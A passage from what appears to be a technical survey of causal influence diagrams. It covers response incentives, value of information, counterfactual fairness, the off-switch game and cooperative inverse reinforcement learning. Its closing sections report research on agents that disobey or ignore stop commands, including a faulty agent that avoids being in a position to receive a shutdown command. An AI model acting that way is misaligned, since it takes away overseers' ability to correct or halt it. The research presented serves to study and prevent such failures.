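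The construction also shows that every requisite observation has value of information in some model, since an agent that could not see W in this model would average 0 instead of 1. Everitt and colleagues describe theirs as the first correct proof of this. Two other groups (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim; Lee and Bareinboim) reached the same result independently in 2020.

### What a positive result leaves open

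A diagram can rule out a response incentive in every model that shares it, but if the diagram allows one, the model the analyst is interested in may still not have one.

In the running example, every optimal policy obeys the command when the prior probability that the user wants the task continued is 0.7. Suppose that probability is 0.95 instead. After a "stop" command, the probability that the user wants the task continued is 0.095/0.14, or about 0.68, so continuing is worth about 0.36 and stopping is worth 0. The best policy is then to continue whatever the command, so there is no response incentive. The test still gives a positive result because the diagram has not changed.

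It is not known how often a model has a response incentive when its diagram admits one. An open path between two variables makes them dependent in almost all models, but no equally strong result can hold for response incentives. At a prior of 0.95, continuing is strictly better than stopping after either command, so it remains the best choice if any of the numbers changes slightly. Models without the incentive are therefore not rare cases that depend on an exact cancellation.

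This asymmetry makes the test more useful for checking that a system can ignore a variable than for checking that it will follow commands. Designers who want a grade-prediction model to be able to ignore an applicant's gender can rely on a negative result. Designers who want a system to follow commands need a positive result, but that doesn't guarantee the system will follow them, so the test mainly serves as a warning. If the result is negative for a corrective instruction, an application that Carey, Lee and Evans mention, the designers have to change the objective or what the agent observes.

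### Errors in the diagram

A negative result is only as reliable as the diagram. Suppose the newspaper tends to arrive late on wet days because rain slows the delivery van. The true diagram then has an arrow from the weather to the newspaper. The path newspaper ← weather → grass is open, and the newspaper is requisite because a late paper is further evidence of rain. An analyst who left out that arrow would wrongly rule out a response incentive.

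Observing how often the variables occur together may not reveal the mistake. Everitt and colleagues give two diagrams that match the same probabilities under every policy but differ in their response incentives. The same can happen with the lawn if we reverse the arrow from the weather to the forecast. A model in which forecasts cause the weather can reproduce all the same frequencies, but it has no directed path from the weather to the sprinkler, so we would wrongly conclude from the test that Mr Jones has no incentive to respond to the weather.

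An analyst who is unsure whether to include an arrow between two chance nodes, or from a chance node to a utility node, should draw it. An unnecessary arrow of this kind cannot make the test miss an incentive, because the function at the arrow's head need not depend on that input. This advice does not extend to arrows into the decision. If the analyst wrongly assumes that the agent can see the user's wish L, observing L blocks the path H ← L → U and the command becomes nonrequisite. The test would then rule out a response incentive on the command, although the real agent, which cannot see L, may have one.

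A fixed diagram also cannot easily represent causal relationships that change over time, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. A stop command might reach an agent by one route when the agent is connected to a network and by another, or not at all, when it is offline.

### More than one decision

Most agents make a series of decisions, and an incentive at one decision can depend on what the agent does at another. Suppose the agent first decides whether to start the task, then sees the command and decides whether to continue. If its rule is never to start, the second decision doesn't affect the utility, and the agent has no reason to respond to the command. If its rule is to start, it then faces the same decision as in the running example.

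The simplest extension is to study one decision at a time and treat all the others as chance nodes. Once the agent has fixed its rules for the other decisions, each of those decisions is a function of its observations, like any other variable in the model. The single-decision theorem then applies, so the test is still sound. If it gives a negative result for X, then for any choice of the other rules, optimal or not, there is a best rule for this decision that does not respond to X.

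Everitt and colleagues warn that fixing the other policies can be unrealistic, because people and systems adapt when their circumstances change. They make an exception for response incentives, because the intervention comes only after every policy is in place. They also consider treating a series of rules as one large decision, but this works only when there is one agent, and it no longer shows which decision an incentive belongs to.

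Positive results become weaker when other decisions are treated as chance nodes, because a chance node can be random when a decision need not be. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives an example with two decisions, D and D′. Both affect the utility, and the agent sees D before it chooses D′. Suppose the agent scores 1 if the two match. If D were a coin toss, the agent would have to look at it. But D is the agent's own choice, so it can plan to choose the same value both times without checking D.

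### Value of information over several decisions

Van Merwijk and colleagues found an exact test for value of information in a large class of diagrams with several decisions. These diagrams are soluble, meaning their decisions can be ordered so that the agent can always choose a best rule for the next decision without knowing which rules it followed before. This condition holds for any agent that remembers all its past observations and decisions, and for some agents that forget things they no longer need.

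The test deletes nonrequisite arrows one at a time, since deleting one can make another nonrequisite. For example, suppose an agent reads a report and decides what to write in a memo, then makes a second decision after seeing both. The memo affects the utility only through the second decision. Since the agent can still see the report, the memo adds nothing, and the test deletes the arrow from the memo to the second decision. The memo then no longer affects the utility, so the test also deletes the arrow from the report to the first decision. The order of the deletions does not affect the final diagram.

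Nilsson and Lauritzen proved in 2000 that a deleted arrow never carries valuable information. Van Merwijk and colleagues proved the converse, that if an arrow from a chance node to a decision remains, the observation has positive value in some model. Their theorem excludes arrows from earlier decisions because of cases like the agent that matches its own choice.

The proof is harder with multiple decisions than with one because a later decision can make an earlier one unnecessary. Suppose X is a fair coin, the agent sees it before both decisions, and the agent scores 1 if its second decision matches X. The agent could copy X at the first decision and then copy the first decision at the second. But it could also ignore X at the first decision and copy it directly at the second, so the first observation has no value in this model.

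Van Merwijk and colleagues' solution is to add a second task that makes the agent reveal its first decision:

1. The environment generates two hidden random bits. The first decision, D, selects one of them, and the agent sees that bit and which one it is.
2. At the second decision, the agent names one of the bits and states its value. It scores one point if the value is correct.
3. It scores another point if the position of the bit it names, 0 or 1, matches X.

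The agent can be certain of the first point only if it names the bit it selected earlier. To be certain of the second point as well, it must have selected the bit whose position matches X, so it needs to see X at the first decision. It then scores 2 every time. If it cannot see X until the second decision, its best average score is 1.75, because half the time it has selected the wrong bit and must either give up one point or guess. For longer decision series, the proof combines many such tasks in a tree and solves them from the last decision back to the first.

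Van Merwijk and colleagues applied their test to a model in which a human suggests an action at every step and an AI system then chooses what to do. The test deletes none of the arrows, so every suggestion can have value for the system. They also added the test to PyCID, an open-source Python library for causal influence diagrams that could previously apply the criterion only to diagrams with one decision. They left response incentives in diagrams with several decisions to future work.

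### Agents that forget

Some diagrams are not soluble. Suppose an agent sees the result of a fair coin flip, Z, when it makes its first decision. By its second decision, it has forgotten Z and sees only its first choice. It scores 1 if its second choice matches Z. The best rule for the second decision depends on the rule the agent used for the first. If it copied the coin, it should copy its first choice, and if it chose the opposite, it should reverse its first choice.

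In this example from Carey, Lee and Evans, remembering the earlier decision is valuable because it carries information about a chance event that the agent cannot otherwise see at the second decision. The agent can use its first decision as a note to itself and score 1 every time, compared with 0.5 if it could not see that decision later. In van Merwijk and colleagues' matching example, the first decision carried no such information, and remembering it had no value because the agent could plan both choices in advance.

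In 2020, Lee and Bareinboim published a sound test for diagrams of this kind, but nobody knew whether it was complete. Carey, Lee and Evans later proved that one of its conditions is necessary. Roughly, if every observation in a diagram fails that condition but passes the ordinary check for relevance, then each observation is material in some model.

The proof has to account for intermediate decisions. At one of these, the agent might see all the clues, work out the answer and pass it on, so that the final decision would not need the observation in question. The construction prevents this by limiting how much information can be passed on. In a small version, there are two hidden bits and a random pointer that selects one of them. At the intermediate decision, the agent sees the pointer and the selected bit, but can pass on only one bit. At the final decision, the agent must name one of the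 hidden bits and give its value. One bit is enough to pass on the value, but not the pointer as well, so the agent also has to see the pointer at the final decision.

Carey, Lee and Evans did not settle whether the remaining conditions of Lee and Bareinboim's test are necessary, and they describe diagrams in which the question is difficult. For an agent that forgets, the test may therefore fail to rule out the value of an observation that is not valuable in any model.

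## Counterfactual fairness, where the response is unwanted

Some designers look for a response incentive because they want a system to follow commands, while others hope not to find one. For example, a university that predicts applicants' grades does not want its predictions to depend on race or gender. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) formally defines a decision as fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group.

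Everitt and colleagues restate the definition for policies. A policy is counterfactually fair with respect to a sensitive attribute A if

P(D_{a′} = d | o, a) = P(D = d | o, a)

for every decision d, every alternative value a′, and every combination of observations o and attribute a that can occur. The right-hand side is the probability that a person with these characteristics receives decision d. The left-hand side is the probability that the same person would receive d if their attribute were a′. Calculating it takes three steps:

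1. Update the probabilities of the background variables on what is known about the person, o and a.
2. Replace the function for A with the constant a′.
3. Recompute everything downstream of A, including the observations and the decision, with the updated background.

The first step keeps the comparison within one person, rather than between two people from different groups who have the same exam score. If one group faces a disadvantage in the exam, its member must have had more ability to earn that score, so the two people differ in ability as well as group.

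### Predicting grades

In Everitt and colleagues' hypothetical example, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the student's education, and education affects the university grade. The predictor receives the student's high school and gender, but not race. Gender does not affect the grade. The utility is the accuracy of the prediction.

Suppose students are equally likely to come from either of two schools, and 80% of students from the first and 40% from the second pass at university. The predictor must output "pass" or "fail" and scores 1 if it is right. The best policy predicts "pass" for the first school and "fail" for the second, and is right with probability (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7.

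Suppose also that there are two racial groups of equal size. Of all students, 20% would attend the first school whatever their race and 20% would attend the second. The other 60% attend the first school if they belong to group 1 and the second if they belong to group 0. Now take a student from group 1 at the first school. Step 1 rules out the students who would always attend the second school, which leaves a probability of 0.2/0.8 = 1/4 that this student would attend the first school regardless of race, and 3/4 that race made the difference. After steps 2 and 3, the student attends the first school, and so is predicted to pass, with probability 1/4. With the student's actual race, the prediction was certain to be "pass", so the policy is counterfactually unfair.

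As with the two sprinkler models, other functions would fit the same attendance figures, but here the choice of function does not affect the conclusion. Every function that fits them gives a probability between 0 and 1/4.

### All optimal policies are unfair, or none need be

Everitt and colleagues proved that a sensitive attribute has a response incentive exactly when no optimal policy is counterfactually fair with respect to it.

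If A has no response incentive, then under some optimal policy, intervening on A does not change the decision in any background. The two probabilities in the definition are then equal, so this policy is counterfactually fair.

For the other direction, suppose that some optimal policy is counterfactually fair. It may still respond to A. For example, if half the students from each school passed, every prediction would be equally good, so the predictor could toss a coin and predict "pass" on heads for the first school and on tails for the second. Every student would have an even chance of being predicted to pass, as fairness requires. But for a given toss, changing a student's race would reverse the prediction if it moved the student to the other school.

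Everitt and colleagues therefore construct a second policy from the fair one. For each combination of observations, they list the decisions that the fair policy makes with positive probability, using the same fixed order each time, and the second policy always makes the first decision on the list. This policy is also optimal, because an optimal policy gives positive probability only to the best decisions. Since the original policy is fair, changing A doesn't change a person's list, so the second policy makes the same decision before and after the change, and A has no response incentive.

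The last step requires that each value of A can occur whatever values A's causes take. Without this assumption, fairness prevents a change in A from adding decisions to the list, but not from removing them. The assumption holds for race in this example because race has no causes in the diagram and both groups exist.

The theorem compares whole sets of policies, so it does not imply that a particular policy is unfair whenever it responds. Kusner and colleagues considered a stricter definition that requires the actual and counterfactual decisions to be equal with probability 1, which the coin-tossing predictor would fail. They kept the weaker version, partly because they were unsure whether independent randomness is unfair.

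### Possible unfairness and rewarded unfairness

Kusner and colleagues proved that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that are not descendants of the sensitive attribute A. Unfairness is therefore possible only if A is an ancestor of the decision. In the grade diagram, both race and gender are ancestors, so a university could build a predictor that is unfair on either ground, such as one that predicts "fail" for every woman.

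The response incentive criterion shows whether the objective could reward such a predictor. Gender carries no information about the grade, so the minimal reduction removes its arrow, and some optimal predictor does not use it. The path from race through high school to the prediction remains. The diagram therefore rules out an incentive for unfairness with respect to gender but not race.

Everitt and colleagues remove the response to race by withholding the high school from the predictor. With the numbers above, the best policy is then to predict "pass" for everyone, which lowers accuracy from 0.7 to 0.6.

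Depending on the pass rates, the incentive can also disappear without any change to the design or its diagram. If the pass rates are 0.8 and 0.6, "pass" is the best prediction for both schools, so the optimal policy ignores the school and does not respond to race. But if the university asks for a probability of passing and scores it by squared error, the best answers are 0.8 and 0.6, and the incentive returns.

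A predictor can use A or its descendants and still be fair. In Kusner and colleagues' example, an insurer predicts accidents from whether a driver owns a red car. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than other drivers. In a linear version, the preference for red cars is X = αA + βU and the accident rate is Y = γU, where A is race and U is aggressiveness. An insurer using a predictor based only on X would charge that racial group more. A predictor that uses both X and A can subtract the effect of race. Its best prediction, (γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A, equals γU, so it doesn't respond to race. Leaving race out of the data, a policy known as fairness through unawareness, causes the unfairness in this example.

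Kusner and colleagues applied a similar correction to a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. They wanted to predict first-year grades, but believed that race and sex had affected every available score. One model inferred each student's knowledge, a hidden variable, and used only that. Another used only the part of each earlier score that race and sex did not explain. The typical prediction error was 0.929 for the first model and 0.918 for the second, compared with 0.873 for a model that used race, sex and the earlier scores. A model that left out only race and sex had an error of 0.894, but it was still unfair under the researchers' assumptions.

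A later method, described in *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025), averages a person's actual and counterfactual predictions, weighted by how common each value of the attribute is. The average is the same whichever group the person belongs to, if the causal model gives the right counterfactual. The paper also extends the definition of fairness from single predictions to sets of possible answers.

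### Comparison with demographic parity

Demographic parity is a simpler requirement, that each group receives each decision at the same rate. The original grade predictor fails it, since it predicts "pass" for 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0. Rosenblatt (2022) argued in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the two requirements are almost equivalent, because every counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies parity and a trivial modification makes any algorithm with parity counterfactually fair. In tests on several data sets, two simple benchmarks did better than three existing algorithms for counterfactual fairness.

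The first claim holds when the attribute shares no causes with the features. Changing everyone's race to a′ then produces the same distribution of features that group a′ already has, so a policy unaffected by the change must treat the groups alike. The claim can fail if the model includes a cause of race, such as the mother's race. A predictor could use the mother's race to give the groups very different results and still be fair with respect to the applicant's own race. Kusner and colleagues reply that anyone who protects race should also protect its causal ancestors.

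Parity alone does not protect individuals. If a policy favours half of each group because of their race and penalises the other half, the effects can cancel out in the group averages. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a university that satisfies parity by admitting only women who faced fewer barriers. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) also rejects the claim that counterfactual fairness and parity are equivalent. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) proves a more limited link: under its assumptions, counterfactual fairness amounts to parity among people with the same value of a hidden variable. That seems the better way to relate the two, because it compares only similar people.

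### When an effect of race or gender may be acceptable

Counterfactual fairness rules out every effect of the attribute on the decision. A well-known case from graduate admissions at Berkeley suggests this is too strict. The university admitted a smaller share of women than of men, but women had applied to more competitive departments. Adjusted for department, women's acceptance rate was slightly higher than men's.

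In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) call department choice a resolving variable, meaning one that the attribute influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if some directed path from the attribute reaches it without passing through a resolving variable. They proved that we cannot, in general, tell from the joint probabilities of the variables whether a predictor shows unresolved discrimination, because two causal graphs can produce the same data even when the path from the attribute to the predictor passes through the resolving variable in only one of them.

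In the grade example, a university may accept the high school as a fair measure of preparation, in which case the only path from race passes through a resolving variable. If the university instead regards unequal access to good schools as the injustice, the same path is unfair, though the response incentive is the same in both cases.

Path-specific fairness allows more detailed judgements. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair if it would have been the same had the attribute differed only along the unfair paths. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) describes a two-pass calculation. The first pass computes every variable with the attribute at its original value. The second changes the attribute and recomputes each variable, using the new values of parents on a chosen path and the old values of all other parents.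 If every path counts as unfair, the result is ordinary counterfactual fairness.

Researchers disagree about how to build a predictor that meets this standard. Suppose department choice is fair, but interviewers give women two points less than men for the same performance, and a woman scores 6. Chiappa and Gillam's method corrects her score to 8 and leaves her department choice unchanged. An earlier method by Nabi and Shpitser limits the unfair effect during training, then averages over the interview scores that an applicant like her might have received. Chiappa and Gillam object that this discards information about how well she did. Their correction keeps that information but depends on an accurate estimate of the two-point penalty.

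Carey and colleagues discuss a test that avoids labelling paths by hand. It treats an incentive as unfair only if the attribute has both a response incentive and value of information. In their example, an insurer predicts accidents from a driver's address, which race affects. Once the insurer knows the address, race adds no information, so the test finds no unfair incentive. This result is hard to accept. The test treats recorded accidents as a fair target, which is doubtful here because the example assumes that the address affects how many accidents are recorded but not how many happen.

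### Unfairness that training adds

A predictor can also widen a gap that exists in the outcomes. In the grade example, 72% of group 1 and 48% of group 0 actually pass, a gap of 0.24. The predicted pass rates are 80% and 20%, a gap of 0.6. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, call this increase introduced total variation. It is the size of the gap in the predictions minus the size of the gap in the outcomes, or 0.36 here.

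The increase comes from requiring the predictor to output either "pass" or "fail". Under squared error it would predict 0.8 for one school and 0.4 for the other, and the average predictions for the groups would differ by 0.24, just as the outcomes do. The predictor would still be counterfactually unfair, but it would not widen the existing gap.

Squared error does not always prevent the problem. In another example from Ashurst and colleagues, equally many men and women have high musical aptitude, and a final test shows no gender gap. The predictor's only input is the result of an earlier test, which all men with high aptitude pass but only 90% of women with high aptitude do. The best predictor under squared error scores men 0.04 higher on average, although the outcomes it was trained on are fair. A failed test can result from either low aptitude or the bias against women, and the predictor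 has no other input to distinguish them.

Letting the predictor see gender removes this gap. Ashurst and colleagues proved that this always works for an optimal predictor if the loss, like squared error, is minimized by predicting the expected outcome. Predictions rise from about 0.10 to 0.14 for women who failed the early test, but fall from 0.905 to 0.903 for women who passed. A woman who passed might reasonably object that the system now lowers her prediction because of her gender.

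Ashurst and colleagues also measured how often predictors have an incentive to widen the gap between groups, which is different from a response incentive. For each type of loss, they generated 1,000 random models that met their graphical conditions. About 20% had an introduced gap above 0.01 when the predictor had to choose a single answer, and 16% did under the better-behaved losses.

### Proxies

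Removing the high school from the grade predictor's inputs leaves an incentive to use a substitute. If race were an input, the predictor would predict "pass" for group 1 and "fail" for group 0, and its accuracy would rise from 0.60 to (0.72 + 0.52)/2 = 0.62. A name or postcode that reveals race would improve accuracy in the same way. Everitt and colleagues suggest checking for value of information to catch this problem early.

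Kilbertus and colleagues define proxy discrimination by intervening on the proxy P instead of on the attribute. A predictor R avoids it if P(R | do(P = p)) is the same for every value p. This prohibits only the effects of race on the decision that pass through the proxy.

Removing the proxy P from the predictor's inputs may not remove its influence, because P can affect other features. Suppose a feature X increases by β for each unit of P, and the predictor is R = λ_P P + λ_X X. Setting P = p contributes (λ_P + λ_X β)p to the prediction. Choosing λ_P = −λ_X β cancels this contribution, but requires the predictor to have P as an input.

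Deciding what counts as a proxy is harder. Ashurst and colleagues describe a system that learns to predict human reviewers' scores for job applicants but is given only each applicant's degree. The reviewers value maths and statistics equally, at 5 points, but add a point for men and subtract one for women. If 80% of the mathematicians are men and 80% of the statisticians are women, the best predictor under squared error scores maths at 5.6 and statistics at 4.4. Degree seems a fair criterion, and the reviewers used it fairly, but in the trained system it acts as a proxy for gender and reproduces part of their bias against women.

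In this example, the overall gap between men and women falls from 2 points to 0.72, so comparing group averages would miss the change along individual paths. Ashurst and colleagues therefore compare the effect along each path before and after training. They prove that a diagram admits an incentive to increase the effect along a chosen set of paths exactly when one of those paths runs from the attribute to the prediction through a requisite observation. This incentive comes close to the path-specific response incentive that Carey and colleagues left to future work. The result also means that it is not safe to label a path "fair" only once, before training.

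### Can anyone intervene on race?

A more basic problem for all the definitions that change a person's race or gender is that it is unclear what such a change means. A person's race is closely tied to their family, neighbourhood and history, and no experiment can assign it at random. Kilbertus and colleagues give this as a reason to study interventions on proxies, which are easier to carry out. According to *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021), we must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the actual one.

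Kusner and colleagues answer that "changing race" is shorthand for many more specific changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make them all together. For instance, researchers can randomise the names on job applications to change the race an employer perceives. This reply works well for perceived race but is less convincing for the effect of race on schooling, where the result depends on which parts of a childhood the analyst imagines changing.

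The analyst also needs the right causal graph. *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* (2026) notes that full graphs are rarely available and that researchers have turned to methods that need only part of one. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) studies the case where the graph is in doubt and describes two measures of unfairness, the share of negative decisions that become positive when the attribute changes and the share of positive decisions that become negative. Both are 0.6 for the original grade predictor. They measure how often a response occurs, as does the probability that a stop command changes an agent's decision.

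Commands raise fewer of these difficulties, because a person can issue the stop command, and do(H = 0) describes that act. Otherwise, the same definition of a response incentive and the same graphical test apply to a command and to a person's race. The path matters for commands as well. A user may want an assistant to respond to their wishes through the instructions they give, but not through private messages it was never meant to read. Designers therefore have to decide which variables should influence a decision, and by which paths, before they can tell whether a response incentive is a fault or a requirement.

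## Why an optimal agent would follow a command

Everitt and colleagues give shutdown as a case where a response incentive is welcome, since designers want a system to shut down when told to. But a maximiser responds to a command only if doing so raises its expected utility. In a diagram with one decision, the command must therefore be a requisite observation, with an open path to the utility. The agent's reason to respond depends on whether that path begins with an arrow into the command or an arrow out of it.

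If the path is H ← L → U, as in the running example, the agent has an informational reason to follow the command, because the command is evidence of the user's wish, which affects the score. If the path is H → U, the agent has a direct reason, because the score depends on the command itself, as it does when designers reward obedience. The reason is also direct when the command affects the score by changing other things in the world. For example, if a foreman's "stop" halts every other machine on a production line, continuing alone may be pointless whatever the foreman wanted.

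Deleting the arrow L → H separates the two. Suppose a coin toss produces the command, so that "continue" and "stop" are equally likely whatever the user wants, and the agent's policy is optimal for this situation. Under the original reward, the path through the user's wish is gone, so the command is nonrequisite. At a prior of 0.7, continuing is worth 0.4 after either command, so the agent always continues. If the designers instead reward obedience itself, as in the earlier variant, the arrow H → U remains and every optimal policy still follows the command. By the user's own standard, an agent that obeys the coin achieves only 0.2, compared with 0.4 for one that ignores it.

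Developers could accidentally teach an agent that "stop" carries no information about the value of continuing if they run shutdown drills on a random schedule during training and score the agent only on the task.

An objective can also give the agent both reasons at once. Suppose the agent receives the original reward, minus a penalty c if it continues after "stop". If a coin flip determines the command, the agent stops only if c is greater than 0.4. If the user gives the command, the agent stops even if c is zero, because the command is good evidence that continuing would do harm.

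### The off-switch game

Informational reasons have a practical attraction, which is that the objective need not mention commands at all. The standard model of them comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot is considering an action whose value to a human is U_a. The human knows this value, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

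- It acts at once and bypasses the human, for example by disabling its off switch. The outcome is worth U_a.
- It proposes the action and waits. The human either lets it go ahead, for U_a, or switches it off, for 0.
- It switches itself off, for 0.

The robot's goal is to maximise the human's utility. Let g(U_a) be the probability that the human lets the robot go ahead. The robot's incentive to wait is the value of waiting minus the value of its best alternative:

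Δ = E[g(U_a) U_a] − max{E[U_a], 0}.

A rational human permits the action exactly when it is worth at least 0. Waiting is then worth E[max(U_a, 0)], which is never less than either alternative, so a robot with this goal has no reason to disable the switch. If the robot thinks U_a could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better. The same argument shows that free information can't hurt a decision maker. It holds even if the robot is confident that the action is good.

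The running example fits this game, with U_a equal to +1 or −1. If the user never made mistakes, Δ would be 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. With one mistake in ten, it is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is also what the agent loses by ignoring the command. A waiting robot has handed over the decision, while the agent in the running example sees the command and can still disregard it. With two commands and two decisions, however, Δ is positive exactly when every optimal policy obeys, because obeying beats "always continue" only if continuing after "stop" has negative value, and it beats "always stop" only if continuing after "continue" has positive value.

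The robot gains by waiting for the human's decision only if it is uncertain of U_a and the human's choice depends on U_a. If the robot is certain of U_a, waiting is worth g(U_a) U_a, which at best equals the value of the better alternative and falls short of it if the human might choose wrongly. If the human's choice is independent of U_a, as it would be if a coin replaced the human, the robot gains nothing by letting itself be switched off.

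For a human who sometimes errs, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a formula that shows the trade-off. If the robot's belief about U_a is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

Δ = σ² E[g′(U_a)] − |μ| P(C),

where g′ is the slope of g and C is the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's choice tracks the value of the action. The second is what overrides would cost if they were random. With μ = 1 and a rational human, Δ is about 0.083 when σ = 1, but only about 0.004 when σ = 0.5. With a human who presses the switch half the time at random, the slope is zero and Δ is −0.5 for either value of σ.

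Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accepted that some robots should not wait for a human's decision. A car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, for example, should not offer the toddler an off switch. In their simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty strengthened the incentive to wait but reduced the robot's value, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same tradeoff, in which a robot that is too certain has little reason to let an irrational human switch it off, while one that is too uncertain asks so often that it is of little use.

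The model also assumes that the human's choice is the robot's only source of information about U_a. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. The information in a command gives the agent a reason to follow it only as long as the human knows something the agent can't find out more easily elsewhere.

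### Commands as evidence about a goal

The off-switch game is a small case of the more general model in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), published earlier that year. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from their behaviour, which it assumes is the best way to obtain that reward. The cooperative version is a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). This reward depends on the state of the world, both players' actions and a parameter θ that represents what the human wants. Only the human observes θ. The robot has a prior over θ and learns more by watching the human act.

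The human therefore has a reason to teach the robot. In one of their examples, θ between 0 and 1 is the value of a paperclip and 1 − θ is the value of a staple. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose all values of θ are equally likely beforehand and the true value is 0.52. A human who thought only about their own two items would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would infer a clear preference for paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, they give up 0.04 but lead the robot to make 50 of each, worth 50.

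Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's action depends only on the current state and its belief about θ. Under such a policy, a command matters only through its effect on the robot's belief and has no authority of its own. If the command changes neither the belief nor the state, the robot acts as it would have without it.

Such policies take a lot of computation to find. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced the complexity exponentially by using the fact that the human knows everything relevant, and their method also works for some humans who are not rational (*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). This let them solve larger problems, in which the human taught, the robot interpreted the human's actions as teaching, and the human obtained more value as a result.

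### When the agent stops listening

If commands matter only as evidence, strong enough beliefs can outweigh them. In the running example, let p be the prior probability that the user wants the task continued. A user who wants it continued says "stop" by mistake with probability 0.1, and a user who wants it stopped says "stop" with probability 0.9. After "stop", continuing is better on average if 0.1p > 0.9(1 − p), which means p > 0.9, so the agent obeys "stop" only if p is below 0.9. By the same reasoning, it obeys "continue" only if p is above 0.1. The command has a response incentive only when p is between these limits.

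This is why the response incentive was absent at a prior of 0.95, where continuing after "stop" is still worth about 0.36. The diagram and the command's reliability are the same as at 0.7.

The threshold depends on the stakes as well as the evidence. If an unwanted continuation causes a loss of k instead of 1, the agent obeys "stop" when p/(1 − p) < 9k. At a prior of 0.95 the left side is 19, so the agent obeys only if k is greater than about 2.11.

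If the prior of 0.95 is right, about 68% of the "stop" commands given at that prior are slips, and a user would be better off on average with an agent that ignored them. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) turned this into a general case for disobedience in *Should Robots be Obedient?* In their model, a human repeatedly orders a robot to take an action, and the robot uses the orders to learn the human's fixed preferences. They measure obedience as the probability that the robot follows an order, and the autonomy advantage as the extra reward the robot gains over one that follows every order. They proved that the optimal robot always obeys if and only if the human is rational, and that in the long run it follows an order only when the ordered action is the best one.

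The running example shows why learning makes the agent less obedient. Suppose the prior is 0.7, the user gives two commands about the same wish, and slips are independent. One "continue" raises the probability that the user wants the task continued to about 0.95, which is above the threshold. If the user then says "stop", the two commands cancel out, the probability returns to 0.7, and the agent carries on. It does so even if the user has changed their mind, because the wish is fixed in the model. The second command still has a response incentive, because it determines what the agent does whenever the first command was "stop".

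### When the agent's model is wrong

All this assumes that the agent has the right prior and the right model of the human. In simulations with ten possible actions, Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model left out some of the features the human cared about was less obedient than it should have been, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. An order given for a reason outside the model looks to the robot like a mistake. Extra, irrelevant features made the robot more obedient, so Milli and colleagues advise designers to err on the side of including more features.

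They also recommend a cruder way to learn, maximum likelihood estimation. An optimal robot weighs the orders against its prior, but a maximum likelihood robot ignores its prior and adopts whichever preferences make the orders so far most probable. They proved that this robot would follow the first order whenever at least one robot that acts on an estimate of the human's preferences would. Its behaviour also does not depend on how error-prone it assumes the human is. In the running example, it obeys a single "stop" at any prior.

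At a true prior of 0.95, obeying every command scores 0.85 and always continuing scores 0.90. If the agent believes the prior is 0.95 but it is really 0.7, obeying scores 0.6 and always continuing scores 0.4. Obeying therefore lowers the score by 0.05 when the agent is right and raises it by 0.2 when the true prior is 0.7. An agent that saw a one in five chance of being wrong in this way would have an overall prior of 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.90, which is exactly the threshold. An optimal agent can thus protect itself against a bad prior only if it already assigns enough probability to the prior being bad.

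Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argued that designers cannot count on an optimal agent following commands. In his example, an agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 to the human and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. With probability 0.1, a programming error has reversed a sign, so the agent believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. This is either 2 or 54, and both are more than 1. The agent can still learn about θ from the human's orders, and θ still affects the score it expects, but no value of θ would change its choice, so the orders have no response incentive.

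The human loses 50 in the 5% of cases where the agent is faulty and θ is 1. This lowers the average by 2.5, which is more than the human can gain in the rest of the game. Adding a shutdown command does not help if the agent decides whether to follow it, because the faulty agent expects to gain by continuing. If the programmers hard-code the response to "shut down", the human can order the safe action and shut the agent down if it disobeys, which gives an average of 0.9. But the faulty agent will then avoid the situation in which it can receive the command, if it is able to. Carey also tried an indifference method, which compensates the agent for shutting down, and found that it worked when avoiding the command left the agent slightly worse off but failed when avoiding it left the agent slightly better off.

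Carey's games use a reversed sign, but he notes that a wrong prior can cause the same failure with only a small change. His broader objection is that people need a shutdown command most when other safeguards have failed. An agent that obeys because the command is informative relies on its prior, its reward function and its model of the human, any of which may also have failed. He would prefer a guarantee that depends on less of the system, such as one small, verified module.

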